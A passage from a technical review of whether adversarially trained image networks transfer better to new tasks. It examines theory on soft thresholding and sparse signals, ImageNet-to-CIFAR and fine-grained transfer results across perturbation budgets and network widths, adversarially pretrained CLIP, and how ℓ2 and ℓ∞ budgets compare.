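Statisticians call this soft thresholding. The paper calls it hard thresholding, but hard thresholding would leave the surviving coordinates at full size. If the estimated signal is (3, 1, 0.2, −0.1), a budget of 0.3 turns it into (2.7, 0.7, 0, 0) before rescaling. This helps if the last two numbers were noise, although it raises the ratio of the first two from 3 to almost 4. A budget of 1 gives (2, 0, 0, 0), which loses a real feature, and a budget of 3 sets every coordinate to zero.

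This helps when the signal is sparse, meaning that few coordinates carry it. With 10,000 coordinates, of which 20 carry a clear signal, and 1,000 examples with noise of variance 1, the noise in each coordinate of the estimate is about 0.03. Over all 10,000 coordinates, its length is about 3.2. A budget of 0.14 would usually remove every coordinate that contains only noise. The 20 real coordinates keep their noise and also shrink by 0.14 each, so the total error is about 0.6 before rescaling.

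For signals with about s non-zero coordinates, Deng and colleagues prove that

$$\text{representation error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{r}{\sqrt{nT}}\left(\sqrt{T}+s\right)\log(T+p)$$

and the excess risk is at most of order

$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{r+\log n}{m}}+r\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{nT}}\right)\log(T+p)$$

This bound replaces the √p in the bound for ordinary training with s times a logarithmic factor. They conclude that adversarial training learns a much better representation when s² is far below p. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers and 1,000 tasks, ignoring the unspecified constants, the term with s is smaller than the term with p only if fewer than about 33 coordinates carry signal. The bound may well be loose, since thresholding clearly helps in the 10,000-coordinate example, where the same comparison would show no gain.

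The label of a photograph rarely depends on only 33 pixels. Deng and colleagues justify assuming sparsity by correctly noting that natural images become sparse after certain transformations. But an ℓ∞ limit on pixels is not an ℓ∞ limit on the transformed coordinates, because rotating the coordinates can change the ℓ∞ norm, although it preserves the ℓ2 norm. The theorem therefore supports ℓ∞ training only if the signal is sparse in the same coordinates that the adversary perturbs.

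The theorem requires ε to exceed a constant times √(log p/n), which is enough to remove the noise, but it also needs an upper limit that it doesn't state. Once ε is larger than every coordinate of every estimated signal, all the classifiers are zero and their SVD gives no information about the representation. The proof counts the coordinates that remain nonzero but doesn't show that they retain enough of the signal.

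### The ImageNet experiments

Deng and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, some on a fixed 10% sample of the photographs. The adversarial networks in the table below were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1. Deng and colleagues used fixed-feature transfer and, like Salman and colleagues, shrank the target photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which is one reason some of the accuracies are low.

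They also tried pseudo-labels, labels that a model generates for unlabelled data. They trained an ordinary network on the 10% sample, used it to label the other 90%, and then trained a new network on all the data. The table shows clean accuracy on the target task.

| Target task | 10% sample, ordinary | 10% sample, adversarial | With pseudo-labels, ordinary | With pseudo-labels, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
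| CIFAR-10 | 73.0% | 82.8% | 78.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 62.6% | 58.4% | 69.5% |
| Aircraft | 17.3% | 21.2% | 19.9% | 24.5% |
| Flowers | 60.7% | 66.9% | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| Food | 33.7% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 40.8% |
| Pets | 43.2% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 59.6% |

Adversarial training helped in every row, with and without pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-10 with the small sample, it added 9.8 points, more than the 5.8 points from adding nine times as many pseudo-labelled photographs. Using both added 14.8 points, nearly the sum of the two gains. The tables don't show how much results vary between runs, which matters for the 2.1-point gain on Food but hardly for the 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-100.

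The theory of pseudo-labels has the same form as before, with the number of unlabelled examples per task replacing n. It assumes signals so strong that nearly all the pseudo-labels are correct. In the experiment, the network that supplied the pseudo-labels had a test accuracy of 44.0% on ImageNet, so probably more than half of them were wrong, but they still helped. Without adversarial training, the network trained with pseudo-labels even transferred better to CIFAR-10 than a network trained on all the true labels. The theory doesn't explain why worse labels would produce better features.

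These experiments are good evidence that adversarial training improved transfer in this setting. They provide little evidence about the mechanism, because Deng and colleagues didn't vary the strength of the source tasks or the sparsity of the signal. An ImageNet network also learns all 1,000 categories at once, rather than a collection of two-class tasks with separate classifiers, and nothing in its training corresponds to dropping a task before an SVD.

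### How much depends on the assumptions

In a linear network, the representation can only keep some directions of the input and drop others. The data determine the right subspace, and adversarial training helps by estimating it with less error. With unlimited source data, ordinary training finds the subspace exactly and the advantage disappears. A deep network builds new features from its inputs, so adversarial training might also change which features it computes, however much data it has, an effect the linear model can't represent.

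The same threshold applies with the logistic loss, which most two-class models use: zero weights minimise the worst-case loss exactly when the estimated signal is no longer than ε. The linear loss keeps falling as an example moves further onto the correct side, so the weights would grow for ever without the limit on length. The logistic loss levels off instead. Above the threshold, its weights grow smoothly from zero rather than jumping to length 1, so a task whose estimated signal is only slightly longer than ε has little influence.

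The main results also assume that the learner knows r. A learner that keeps fewer than r directions loses part of the signal, and one that keeps more fills the extra directions with noise. Deng and colleagues say that r could be estimated first, but their proofs don't cover that step. ResNet-50's designers chose the size of its representation, 2,048 numbers, without measuring any r.

Real tasks may not share a subspace exactly. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) develops a theory for tasks whose representations are similar but not identical, and cites earlier work suggesting that a frozen representation may not always work well. In its analysis, performance on a task also depends strongly on the length of the task's signal.

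### Stronger regularisation without an adversary

An ordinary penalty on large weights can also hurt the source task and help the target. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) proves this for ridge regression when transfer starts from the source weights and penalises the target model for moving away from them.

Suppose the true source weights are (1, 0) and the true target weights are (0.8, 0.6). The most useful starting point in the source direction is (0.8, 0). Source training pulls the weights towards (1, 0), which is too long, so a stronger penalty helps by shrinking them towards (0.8, 0). Hedges measures the alignment ρ as the inner product of the two weight vectors divided by the squared length of the source vector, which is 0.8 here. The best source penalty for transfer is larger than the best penalty for the source task whenever ρ is between 0 and 1, and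 smaller when ρ is above 1. In simulations, the best penalty for transfer was about 1.6 times the best penalty for the source task at ρ = 0.8, and about 0.7 times at ρ = 1.2.

Small neural networks behaved similarly. On MNIST, with some digits as the source task and others as the target, source accuracy peaked at a weight decay of about 0.00001 and transfer accuracy at about 0.01. On CIFAR-10 the peaks were at about 0.001 and 0.01. Since 0.01 was the largest value Hedges tried, the best setting for transfer may be higher.

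So a fall in source accuracy together with a rise in target accuracy doesn't show that robustness is responsible. But Hedges's mechanism fits full-network transfer better than fixed-feature transfer, because a new final layer can undo a change that only rescales the features. To improve frozen features, a regulariser has to change their directions, as thresholding does in Deng and colleagues' model.

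### When the robustness itself transfers

More recent theoretical work examines robustness on new tasks and finds a loss of clean accuracy that more data can't remove. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The network receives N labelled examples of a task and one unlabelled query, and has to classify the query without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2026) analysed single-layer networks, and Kumano extends that analysis to networks with many layers.

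Kumano studies tasks that all use the same two bell-shaped clouds of points, rotated differently for each task. During pretraining, an adversary perturbs the queries within an ℓ2 budget and leaves the labelled examples clean. Kumano proves that if the budget is smaller than the length of the signal, a deep enough network pretrained this way on T tasks comes close to the lowest possible error under attack on unseen tasks. The gap is of order 1/√T + 1/N, where N is the number of examples, so it vanishes as T and N both grow. Except in a special case, ordinary pretraining doesn't reach that optimum even with unlimited data.

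The cost comes from how the two kinds of training weigh features. With unlimited data, ordinary training divides each feature's average by its variance, so it relies heavily on weak features that are very consistent. Adversarial training adds a constant τ to every variance first, and τ grows with the budget:

$$\text{ordinary: }\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i}\qquad\qquad\text{adversarial: }\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

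Here the features vary independently, and μ_i and λ_i are the average and variance of feature i. Suppose two features have averages 0.5 and 1 and variances 0.1 and 1. Ordinary training gives them weights of 5 and 1. Adversarial training with τ = 1, which corresponds to a perturbation of length about 0.68, gives them weights of about 0.45 and 0.5. This raises the clean error from 3.1% to 8.1% but lowers the error under attack from 48.8% to 30.1%. In the special case where both variances are equal, the two methods give weight vectors with the same direction, so there is no trade-off.

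Deng and colleagues' model leaves out this bias because its linear loss depends on the average signal but not on the variances. The two theories are therefore compatible. Deng and colleagues describe how perturbations can reduce estimation error when source data are limited, while the other theory describes a bias that remains even with unlimited data.

In Kumano's simulations, the effect of adversarial pretraining on clean accuracy depended on the number of labelled examples per task. With 10 examples, clean accuracy was 84.6% after ordinary pretraining and 84.8% after adversarial pretraining, so the added robustness did not reduce it. With 1,000 examples, clean accuracy was lower after adversarial pretraining (94.0%, compared with 98.4%), but accuracy under attack was higher (77.6%, compared with 45.1%).

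Kumano also tested standard six-layer transformers on pairs of image classes that were absent from pretraining, after compressing each image to a few hundred numbers. On Caltech-256, which contains photographs of everyday objects, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The adversary perturbed the compressed numbers rather than the pixels, and each task included 100 labelled examples, so the losses in clean accuracy may not carry over to a frozen ImageNet network with a new final layer.

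## Transfer accuracy across perturbation budgets: image experiments

In the linear theory, a larger budget can help transfer until training discards something the target task needs. Transfer accuracy in deep image networks similarly rises and then falls as the budget grows, but the turning point differs greatly between tasks. The main evidence is still the 2020 study by Salman and colleagues. When they froze a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and fitted a new final layer, it was 15 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary ResNet-50, but eight points less accurate on Pets. Their networks are now old designs, and nobody seems to have published a comparable sweep on newer ones.

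### Forty networks and twelve tasks

They used four architectures: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-50, and two versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. For each architecture, they trained one network normally on ImageNet and nine adversarially, with ℓ2 budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. They trained all 40 networks on the same schedule of 90 passes through the dataset, so the budget should be the only difference between networks of the same architecture.

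The twelve target tasks vary in image size, subject and amount of training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs only 32 pixels wide. Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 cover everyday objects, SUN397 covers scenes, and DTD covers textures. The other six each divide one kind of thing into finer classes: 500 species of bird in Birdsnap, 196 models of car in Cars, 100 models of aircraft in Aircraft, 102 kinds of flower in Flowers, 101 dishes in Food, and 37 breeds of cat and dog in Pets. The training sets range from 2,040 photographs in Flowers to 75,750 in Food.

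In the frozen networks, Salman and colleagues fixed the weights but not the batch statistics, the running averages that a ResNet uses to rescale its internal signals. These averages could still adapt to the target photographs.

### Frozen features

The table shows the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 with frozen features, in per cent. The last column gives the best of all ten budgets, including those not shown. The bottom row shows the same networks' accuracy on ImageNet itself.

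| Task | ε = 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 91.10 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.94 | 65.61 | 74.18 | 77.14 | 79.43 | 78.20 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 38.79 | 41.64 | 41.83 | 39.32 | 37.65 | 1 |
| Caltech-101 | 88.95 | 90.54 | 91.04 | 91.07 | 87.43 | 84.35 | 1 |
| Cars | 44.52 | 46.15 | 47.28 | 45.58 | 40.34 | 36.32 | 0.5 |
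| Birdsnap | 48.35 | 49.19 | 47.48 | 45.38 | 37.10 | 30.95 | 0.1 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 82.10 | 81.21 | 79.72 | 75.42 | 71.07 | 0.05 |
| Food | 65.49 | 65.02 | 64.23 | 62.86 | 58.90 | 55.77 | 0.05 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 89.57 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 | 0.03 |
| DTD | 68.14 | 68.21 | 65.21 | 63.97 | 59.59 | 57.68 | 0.01 |
| SUN397 | 54.69 | 53.45 | 53.43 | 51.88 | 49.30 | 46.84 | 0.01 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 91.26 | 90.52 | 89.70 | 86.49 | 83.85 | 0 |
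| ImageNet (source) | 75.80 | 74.78 | 73.16 | 70.43 | 62.83 | 56.13 | 0 |

The two CIFAR tasks show most clearly that source accuracy can fall while transfer improves. At ε = 3, the network lost 13 points on ImageNet and gained 21 on CIFAR-100. Even on these tasks the improvement has a limit, since both CIFAR accuracies fell between ε = 3 and ε = 5.

On the other tasks the gains were small and ended early. Accuracy on Caltech-101 was two points above the ordinary network's at ε = 1, but below it at ε = 3 and nearly five points below at ε = 5. On Pets the gain never exceeded 0.4 points, and accuracy was already below the ordinary network's at ε = 0.25 and 14 points below at ε = 5. Adversarial training still improved accuracy on five of the twelve tasks at ε = 1, but only on the two CIFAR tasks and Aircraft at ε = 3.

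The smallest peaks in accuracy are probably noise. On DTD, accuracy rose from 68.1% at ε = 0 to 70.2% at ε = 0.01, then fell to 67.5% at ε = 0.03, even though these budgets are all tiny. The drops at large budgets are much more consistent. Accuracy on every non-CIFAR task fell when ε increased from 1 to 3, and again from 3 to 5.

The large CIFAR gains also start from a low baseline. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and 73.9% on CIFAR-100 for an ordinary supervised ResNet with a new linear final layer. Against those figures, the best adversarial ResNet-50 would be ahead by about three points on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100, not 15 and 21. This comparison mixes two sets of training choices, and a better way of fitting the final layer might also raise the adversarial networks' accuracy. Still, the comparison suggests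 that part of the gain depends on the transfer procedure.

### Retraining the whole network

Full-network transfer shrinks nearly all of these differences. The next table gives the change in ResNet-50's accuracy, in points, when the budget rises from 0 to 5.

| Task | Frozen features | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +20.26 | +1.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | +14.55 | +0.95 |
| Food | −9.72 | −0.75 |
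| Birdsnap | −17.40 | −2.33 |
| Caltech-256 | −11.14 | −6.38 |
| Pets | −14.23 | −5.36 |

Most of the lost accuracy returned on Food and Birdsnap, but only about half returned on Caltech-256 and about three-fifths on Pets. This may be because ImageNet also contains everyday objects and many dog breeds, so an ordinary network starts with features that suit Caltech-256 and Pets unusually well.

Salman and colleagues also used their ResNet-50s as starting points for object detection (drawing a box around each object and naming it) and instance segmentation (marking each object's pixels). On every benchmark, the best adversarially trained network outperformed the ordinary one.

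However, the selection favoured the adversarial networks. On COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects, the researchers briefly trained a detector from the network at each budget, then gave full training only to the best three and the ordinary network. The detection software's default settings also suited a different ordinary ResNet-50, from the architecture's original release, which scored 0.07 points higher than the best adversarial network on COCO detection. So these experiments show that adversarial networks are usable starting points for detection, but give weaker evidence that they improve on ordinary ones.

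### Why the best budget differs between tasks

Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on a dataset's granularity, meaning how fine a detail a classifier has to detect. They illustrate this with images that are black except for one pixel, which has the value δ in one class and 0 in the other. An ordinary network can separate the classes however small δ is, but a network that has learned to ignore all changes up to the budget ε can't if δ is less than ε. If δ is 0.5, for example, the classes remain separable with a budget of 0.1 but not with a budget of 3.

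Resolution matters because every target photograph is enlarged to suit an ImageNet network. At test time, a CIFAR photograph goes from 32 pixels wide to 256. If the enlargement copies pixels, each original pixel becomes a block of 64, and a difference of δ in that pixel becomes a difference of ℓ2 length 8δ. A given budget therefore removes less of what matters in a CIFAR photograph than in a sharp photograph with details one pixel wide.

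To test this, they shrank the photographs in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32, enlarged them again and repeated the transfer experiments. With frozen features, ResNet-50's best budget was now between 1 and 5 on every task. The results for CIFAR hardly changed, as expected, because its photographs were already that small. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on five of the other tasks.

| Task | Full size, ε = 0 | Full size, ε = 1 | Shrunk, ε = 0 | Shrunk, ε = 1 |
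|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 90.92 | 87.84 | 53.98 | 70.16 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.21 | 79.72 | 42.73 | 58.93 |
| Flowers | 91.28 | 89.70 | 66.65 | 77.23 |
| Food | 65.49 | 62.86 | 36.46 | 46.16 |
| Aircraft | 37.27 | 41.83 | 15.87 | 25.89 |

On Pets, a perturbation budget of 1 lowered transfer accuracy by three points on full-size images and raised it by 16 on shrunken ones. This ties the best budget to image resolution but doesn't establish why, and Salman and colleagues call resolution a crude proxy for granularity.

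The single-pixel argument explains why a large budget can stop doing harm on shrunken photographs, which no longer contain the fine details that it teaches a network to ignore. But the argument can't explain a gain, because the ordinary network in the example is right for every δ and an adversarial network can at best equal it. Nor does shrinking and enlarging a photograph move the classes further apart, since it mostly averages neighbouring pixels. The gain more likely arises because the ordinary network gets worse. If its features rely on fine detail, they will work badly on blurred photographs, and its accuracy on Pets did fall by 37 points, compared with 18 for the adversarial network.

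Granularity in the everyday sense doesn't predict the full-size results well either. ResNet-50's best budget was larger for Aircraft (1) than for Caltech-256 (0.05), even though telling aircraft models apart should require finer detail than telling everyday objects apart.

More recent work on robustness supports the view that a budget's strength depends on the data. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared fast methods of adversarial training at the same ℓ∞ budget on several datasets, including PathMNIST, a set of medical images with finer textures and smaller distances between classes than CIFAR-10. Several methods that work on CIFAR-10 lost nearly all their robustness on PathMNIST. But they trained and tested on the same task, so their results don't directly measure transfer.

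Deng and colleagues found gains with a ResNet-18 on shrunken photographs, but these gains may well reverse on sharp ones. In the shrinking experiment, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-18, at the same ℓ2 budget of 1, also gained on the shrunken versions of Pets, Flowers and Food. On the full-size photographs, it lost six points on Pets, three on Flowers and four on Food.

### A jump in the widest network

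Salman and colleagues' main comparison takes the best ordinary network and the best adversarial one for each task, whatever their architecture. The benefit looks broader in this comparison than it does for ResNet-50 alone. The table below gives the adversarial network's lead in points. The middle column repeats the frozen-feature comparison without the network that is four times as wide, using the appendix results for the three narrower architectures.

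| Task | Frozen features, headline | Frozen features, without the widest | Whole network, headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | +21.08 | +20.47 | +3.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | +14.21 | +13.88 | +0.98 |
| Cars | +6.81 | +2.65 | 0.00 |
| Aircraft | +5.72 | +3.14 | +0.07 |
| Food | +3.59 | +0.15 | +0.49 |
| SUN397 | +2.78 | −0.75 | +1.07 |
| Caltech-101 | +2.53 | +1.68 | +0.82 |
| Birdsnap | +2.35 | +0.84 | +0.51 |
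| Caltech-256 | +2.29 | +0.56 | +1.38 |
| Flowers | +0.22 | −0.64 | −0.19 |
| Pets | +0.16 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| DTD | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.94 |

In full-network transfer, eight of the twelve gains were statistically significant over ten trials, though most were about one percentage point or less. With frozen features, the gain on Food nearly disappeared when the widest network was excluded, and the gain on SUN397 became a loss.

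The widest network's entire gain comes at the smallest budget, ε = 0.01. On Food, its accuracy rose from 65.0% with ordinary training to 69.3%, then fell at every larger budget. On SUN397, it rose from 55.9% to 58.8% and then fell in the same way. Its accuracy also jumped at the smallest budget on most of the other tasks. The jump was 15 points on CIFAR-100, where none of the three narrower networks changed by more than about two points at that budget.

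Robustness is unlikely to have caused this. Even if the adversary used the whole budget of 0.01 on a single colour value, that value would change by less than three steps on the 0–255 scale. More likely, though this is only an inference, something was unusual about the ordinary version of the widest network, perhaps an unlucky training run or a difference in training that the paper doesn't mention. Its ImageNet accuracy shows no sign of a fault, at 77.9% compared with 78.0% at ε = 0.01. It's also possible that very wide networks do benefit from tiny perturbations.

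Training several ordinary networks of this width from different random starts would help settle the matter. The ten trials probably repeated only the transfer step, starting from the same ImageNet network each time, since Salman and colleagues mention having to limit training of the widest networks because it took so much compute.

If we measure the widest network's gains from ε = 0.01 instead of from the ordinary version, CIFAR-100 still gains eight points and CIFAR-10 nearly six. Cars gains almost five, but its results are erratic, with accuracy of 49.5% at a budget of 0.25, 38.8% at 0.5 and 48.7% at 1. Every other task gains less than one point. On this reading, frozen features benefit greatly and dependably only on low-resolution photographs.

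### Width and source accuracy

Earlier research had found that widening a network harms transfer. Salman and colleagues report that this holds for networks trained ordinarily but not for adversarially trained ones. At ε = 3, each increase in width from ResNet-50 upwards raised frozen-feature accuracy on all twelve tasks. With ordinary training, the first doubling of width raised accuracy on eleven tasks, but the second lowered it on ten.

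The apparent limit for ordinary networks therefore comes entirely from the second doubling of width, which depends on the one network that looks unusual. At ε = 0.01 the second doubling raised accuracy on all twelve tasks. The contrast also mostly disappears in full-network transfer, where both doublings helped ordinary networks on nine tasks. There is good evidence that adversarial networks improve with width, but only weak evidence that ordinary networks do not.

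Wider networks also lose less on the source task. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for each architecture, in per cent.

| Network | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79 | 62.32 | 53.12 | 45.59 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80 | 70.43 | 62.83 | 56.13 |
| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 76.97 | 73.41 | 66.90 | 60.94 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 77.91 | 75.51 | 69.67 | 65.20 |

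With adversarial training at ε = 3, quadrupling the width of ResNet-50 added seven points of ImageNet accuracy, compared with two for ordinary training. This difference alone might explain why adversarially trained networks gain more from width.

Salman and colleagues propose that source accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. To test the effect of accuracy, they trained six further architectures with a budget of 3 and retrained the whole network on each target task.

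As ImageNet accuracy rose from 41.0% for the small MNASNet to 66.1% for the much larger DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 96.0% to 98.7%. A straight-line fit explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among these adversarially trained networks, and 79% among their ordinary counterparts. The correlation was also strong on most other tasks. Source accuracy is still a useful guide to transfer, provided the networks were trained with the same budget.

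The second half is harder to test because a more robust network of the same architecture is usually less accurate on ImageNet, so matching the accuracies means comparing different architectures. DenseNet-161 at ε = 3 and an ordinary MobileNet-v2, a small network meant for phones, had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (66.1% and 65.3%). The robust DenseNet reached 91.9% on Pets, against 89.8% for the MobileNet. An ordinary DenseNet-161 did better than both, with 94.6%, so the robust DenseNet's lead over the MobileNet may be due to its architecture rather than its robustness.

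The results resemble those of ResNet-50 when each adversarial network is compared with its own ordinary version. All six adversarial networks did better on both CIFAR tasks and worse on Caltech-256, Cars, Flowers and Pets. On those four tasks, greater robustness at this budget did not make up for the lower source accuracy.

### The cost on ImageNet today

Better architectures and training methods have raised the accuracy of adversarially trained networks since 2020, but a gap with ordinary networks remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 30 ImageNet networks in the RobustBench ranking, where the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The ranked networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images, and the differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

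Mean clean accuracy rose from 62.6% for networks published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year in the ranking. The most robust network, a large transformer called Swin-L, reaches 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under attack. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 12 points at the same ℓ∞ budget.

The average gap of 8.5 points is only a rough estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. For many architectures, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracy from the first published training recipe, even where a later recipe had improved it, so the gap from the best ordinary training is probably larger. The adversarial networks were also trained with various recipes. And because the ranking uses a fixed perturbation budget, it can't show how the gap grows with ε for modern networks, as the table does for the ResNets.

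Larger networks have reached even higher clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, lists two very large adversarially trained vision transformers with 83.9% clean accuracy, higher than any network in Bunzel's comparison. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, whereas a ResNet slides small filters over the image. The survey's table doesn't give the transformers' accuracy after ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training reduced their clean accuracy.

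Adversarial training with a very small budget may even raise clean accuracy on the source task. In *RobustART* (2021), a partial form of it with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 did so for transformers but lowered clean accuracy for convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets. The best budget for transfer might therefore differ between the two families too. *RobustART* also warns that adversarial examples may be too hard to fit when added to the heavy image distortions in the best transformer training recipes.

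### Transformers and image-text encoders

Finding that budget would require training the same transformer at many values of ε and measuring transfer at each. No study published since 2025 seems to have done this with networks trained adversarially from the start, and probably none has done it with self-supervised encoders, which learn a representation without human labels.

Recent work usually uses one budget or varies it at a later stage. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024) started from two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, both adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. In its experiments with a full-sized transformer, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) varied the number of examples and the signal strength, but kept the budget at one-twentieth of the signal and tested on the training task.

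*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared several budgets, but only for adversarial training on the target task. It also gives a practical reason for the lack of sweeps. A transformer trained adversarially from scratch on CIFAR-10 had barely reached 26% accuracy on the training images after 40 passes through the data. The paper used a ResNet-50 for its experiment on training from scratch.

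The largest recent experiment with adversarial pretraining involved training a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify photographs without training on the target task. It turns the photograph and each class name into vectors and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the image encoder adversarially from the start on about a billion captioned web images. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for most of the training and 8/255 in a short final stage with larger images.

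They compared their model, ΔCLIP, with two ordinary ones. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent. EuroSAT is a set of satellite photographs.

| Task | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Cars | 79.4 | 89.6 | 91.7 |
| Aircraft | 33.3 | 25.0 | 40.3 |
| Flowers | 78.2 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
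| Pets | 93.6 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 | 62.3 | 37.8 |

ΔCLIP did about as well as the ordinary models on Pets and Flowers, where large budgets had clearly hurt the frozen ResNets. But it lost a lot of accuracy on EuroSAT, which shows that an average over tasks can still hide a failure on a single task.

We can't tell from these figures whether adversarial training helped. ΔCLIP is larger than the other two models, it was trained on more images, and half of its captions were synthetic. Unlike the others, it was also trained to generate captions. Any of these differences might explain the gains on Cars and Aircraft, or hide a drop in accuracy caused by adversarial training. There is no comparison with a model of the same size trained on the same data without adversarial training.

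A proper sweep would need that ordinary model and several more adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training often adds five to ten times as much compute to CLIP training. Their one model took about a week on a cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips, so training one at each of the nine budgets in the 2020 sweep would take the same cluster about two months.

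## How the choice of norm changes the result

The choice between an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ budget seems to matter much less for transfer than the size of the budget. When Salman and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 and fitted a new final layer for CIFAR-100, the best ℓ∞ budget raised accuracy by 21.6 points and the best ℓ2 budget by 21.5. Other researchers have reported an advantage for ℓ2, or even a loss of accuracy with ℓ∞, but differences in budget strength and baseline networks can explain most of this.

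### One scale for two norms

The longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows changes all 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by ε, and has an ℓ2 length of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388\,\varepsilon$$

On a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of up to about 6.1, and even a budget of 0.5/255 allows a length of 0.76. An ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 each allow perturbations that the other forbids, even though 3 is almost 200 times 4/255. The ℓ2 budget lets nine colour values go all the way from 0 to 1, which is far more than the ℓ∞ budget allows for any single value. The ℓ∞ budget lets the whole image become 4/255 brighter, and that perturbation is about twice as long as the ℓ2 budget permits.

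The maximum length also tends to overstate how strong an ℓ∞ budget is. For a small perturbation, the worst-case rise in the loss is ε times the dual norm of the input gradient g, so the two budgets are equally strong when

$$\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_\infty\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

To be as strong as an ℓ∞ budget, an ℓ2 budget must be 388 times as large if the loss is equally sensitive to every pixel value, but only the same size if a single value matters. If the loss depended equally on only 1% of the values, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would be as strong as an ℓ2 budget of about 0.6. The ratio therefore depends on the network, and it can change during training because an ℓ∞ adversary penalises a network for relying on many values at once.

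A more practical way to match budgets is by how much they reduce accuracy on the source task. Salman and colleagues trained ResNet-50s at five ℓ∞ budgets, on the same schedule as their ℓ2 networks. The last column below estimates the ℓ2 budget that would give the same ImageNet accuracy, by linear interpolation between their ℓ2 results (and slight extrapolation past the largest budget for the bottom row).

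| ℓ∞ budget | Maximum ℓ2 length | ImageNet accuracy | ℓ2 budget with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.76 | 73.73% | 0.35 |
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 72.05% | 0.7 |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 69.10% | 1.35 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 63.86% | 2.7 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 54.53% | 5.5 |

In every row the matching ℓ2 budget is about 45% of the maximum length, though it is about half for ResNet-18 and a little over 40% for the double-width ResNet-50. The conversion is rough because networks that lose the same accuracy on ImageNet can have different features, but it is much more informative than comparing values of ε.

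### The ℓ∞ sweep on CIFAR

Salman and colleagues tested their ℓ∞ networks on only two target tasks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows ResNet-50's clean accuracy in per cent.

| Task and method | ε = 0 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frozen features | 78.16 | 90.55 | 91.51 | 92.74 | 93.35 | 93.68 |
| CIFAR-100, frozen features | 55.57 | 72.89 | 74.16 | 76.22 | 77.17 | 76.70 |
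| CIFAR-10, whole network | 97.14 | 97.69 | 97.84 | 97.98 | 97.92 | 98.01 |
| CIFAR-100, whole network | 84.75 | 86.12 | 86.48 | 87.06 | 86.90 | 86.21 |

The smallest budget produced 17 of the 22 points gained on CIFAR-100 with frozen features. It changes each pixel value by at most half a step on the 0–255 scale, but these changes add up across the whole image. By source accuracy, this budget matches an ℓ2 budget of about 0.35. The ℓ2 networks on either side of that, at 0.25 and 0.5, reached 71.3% and 74.2%.

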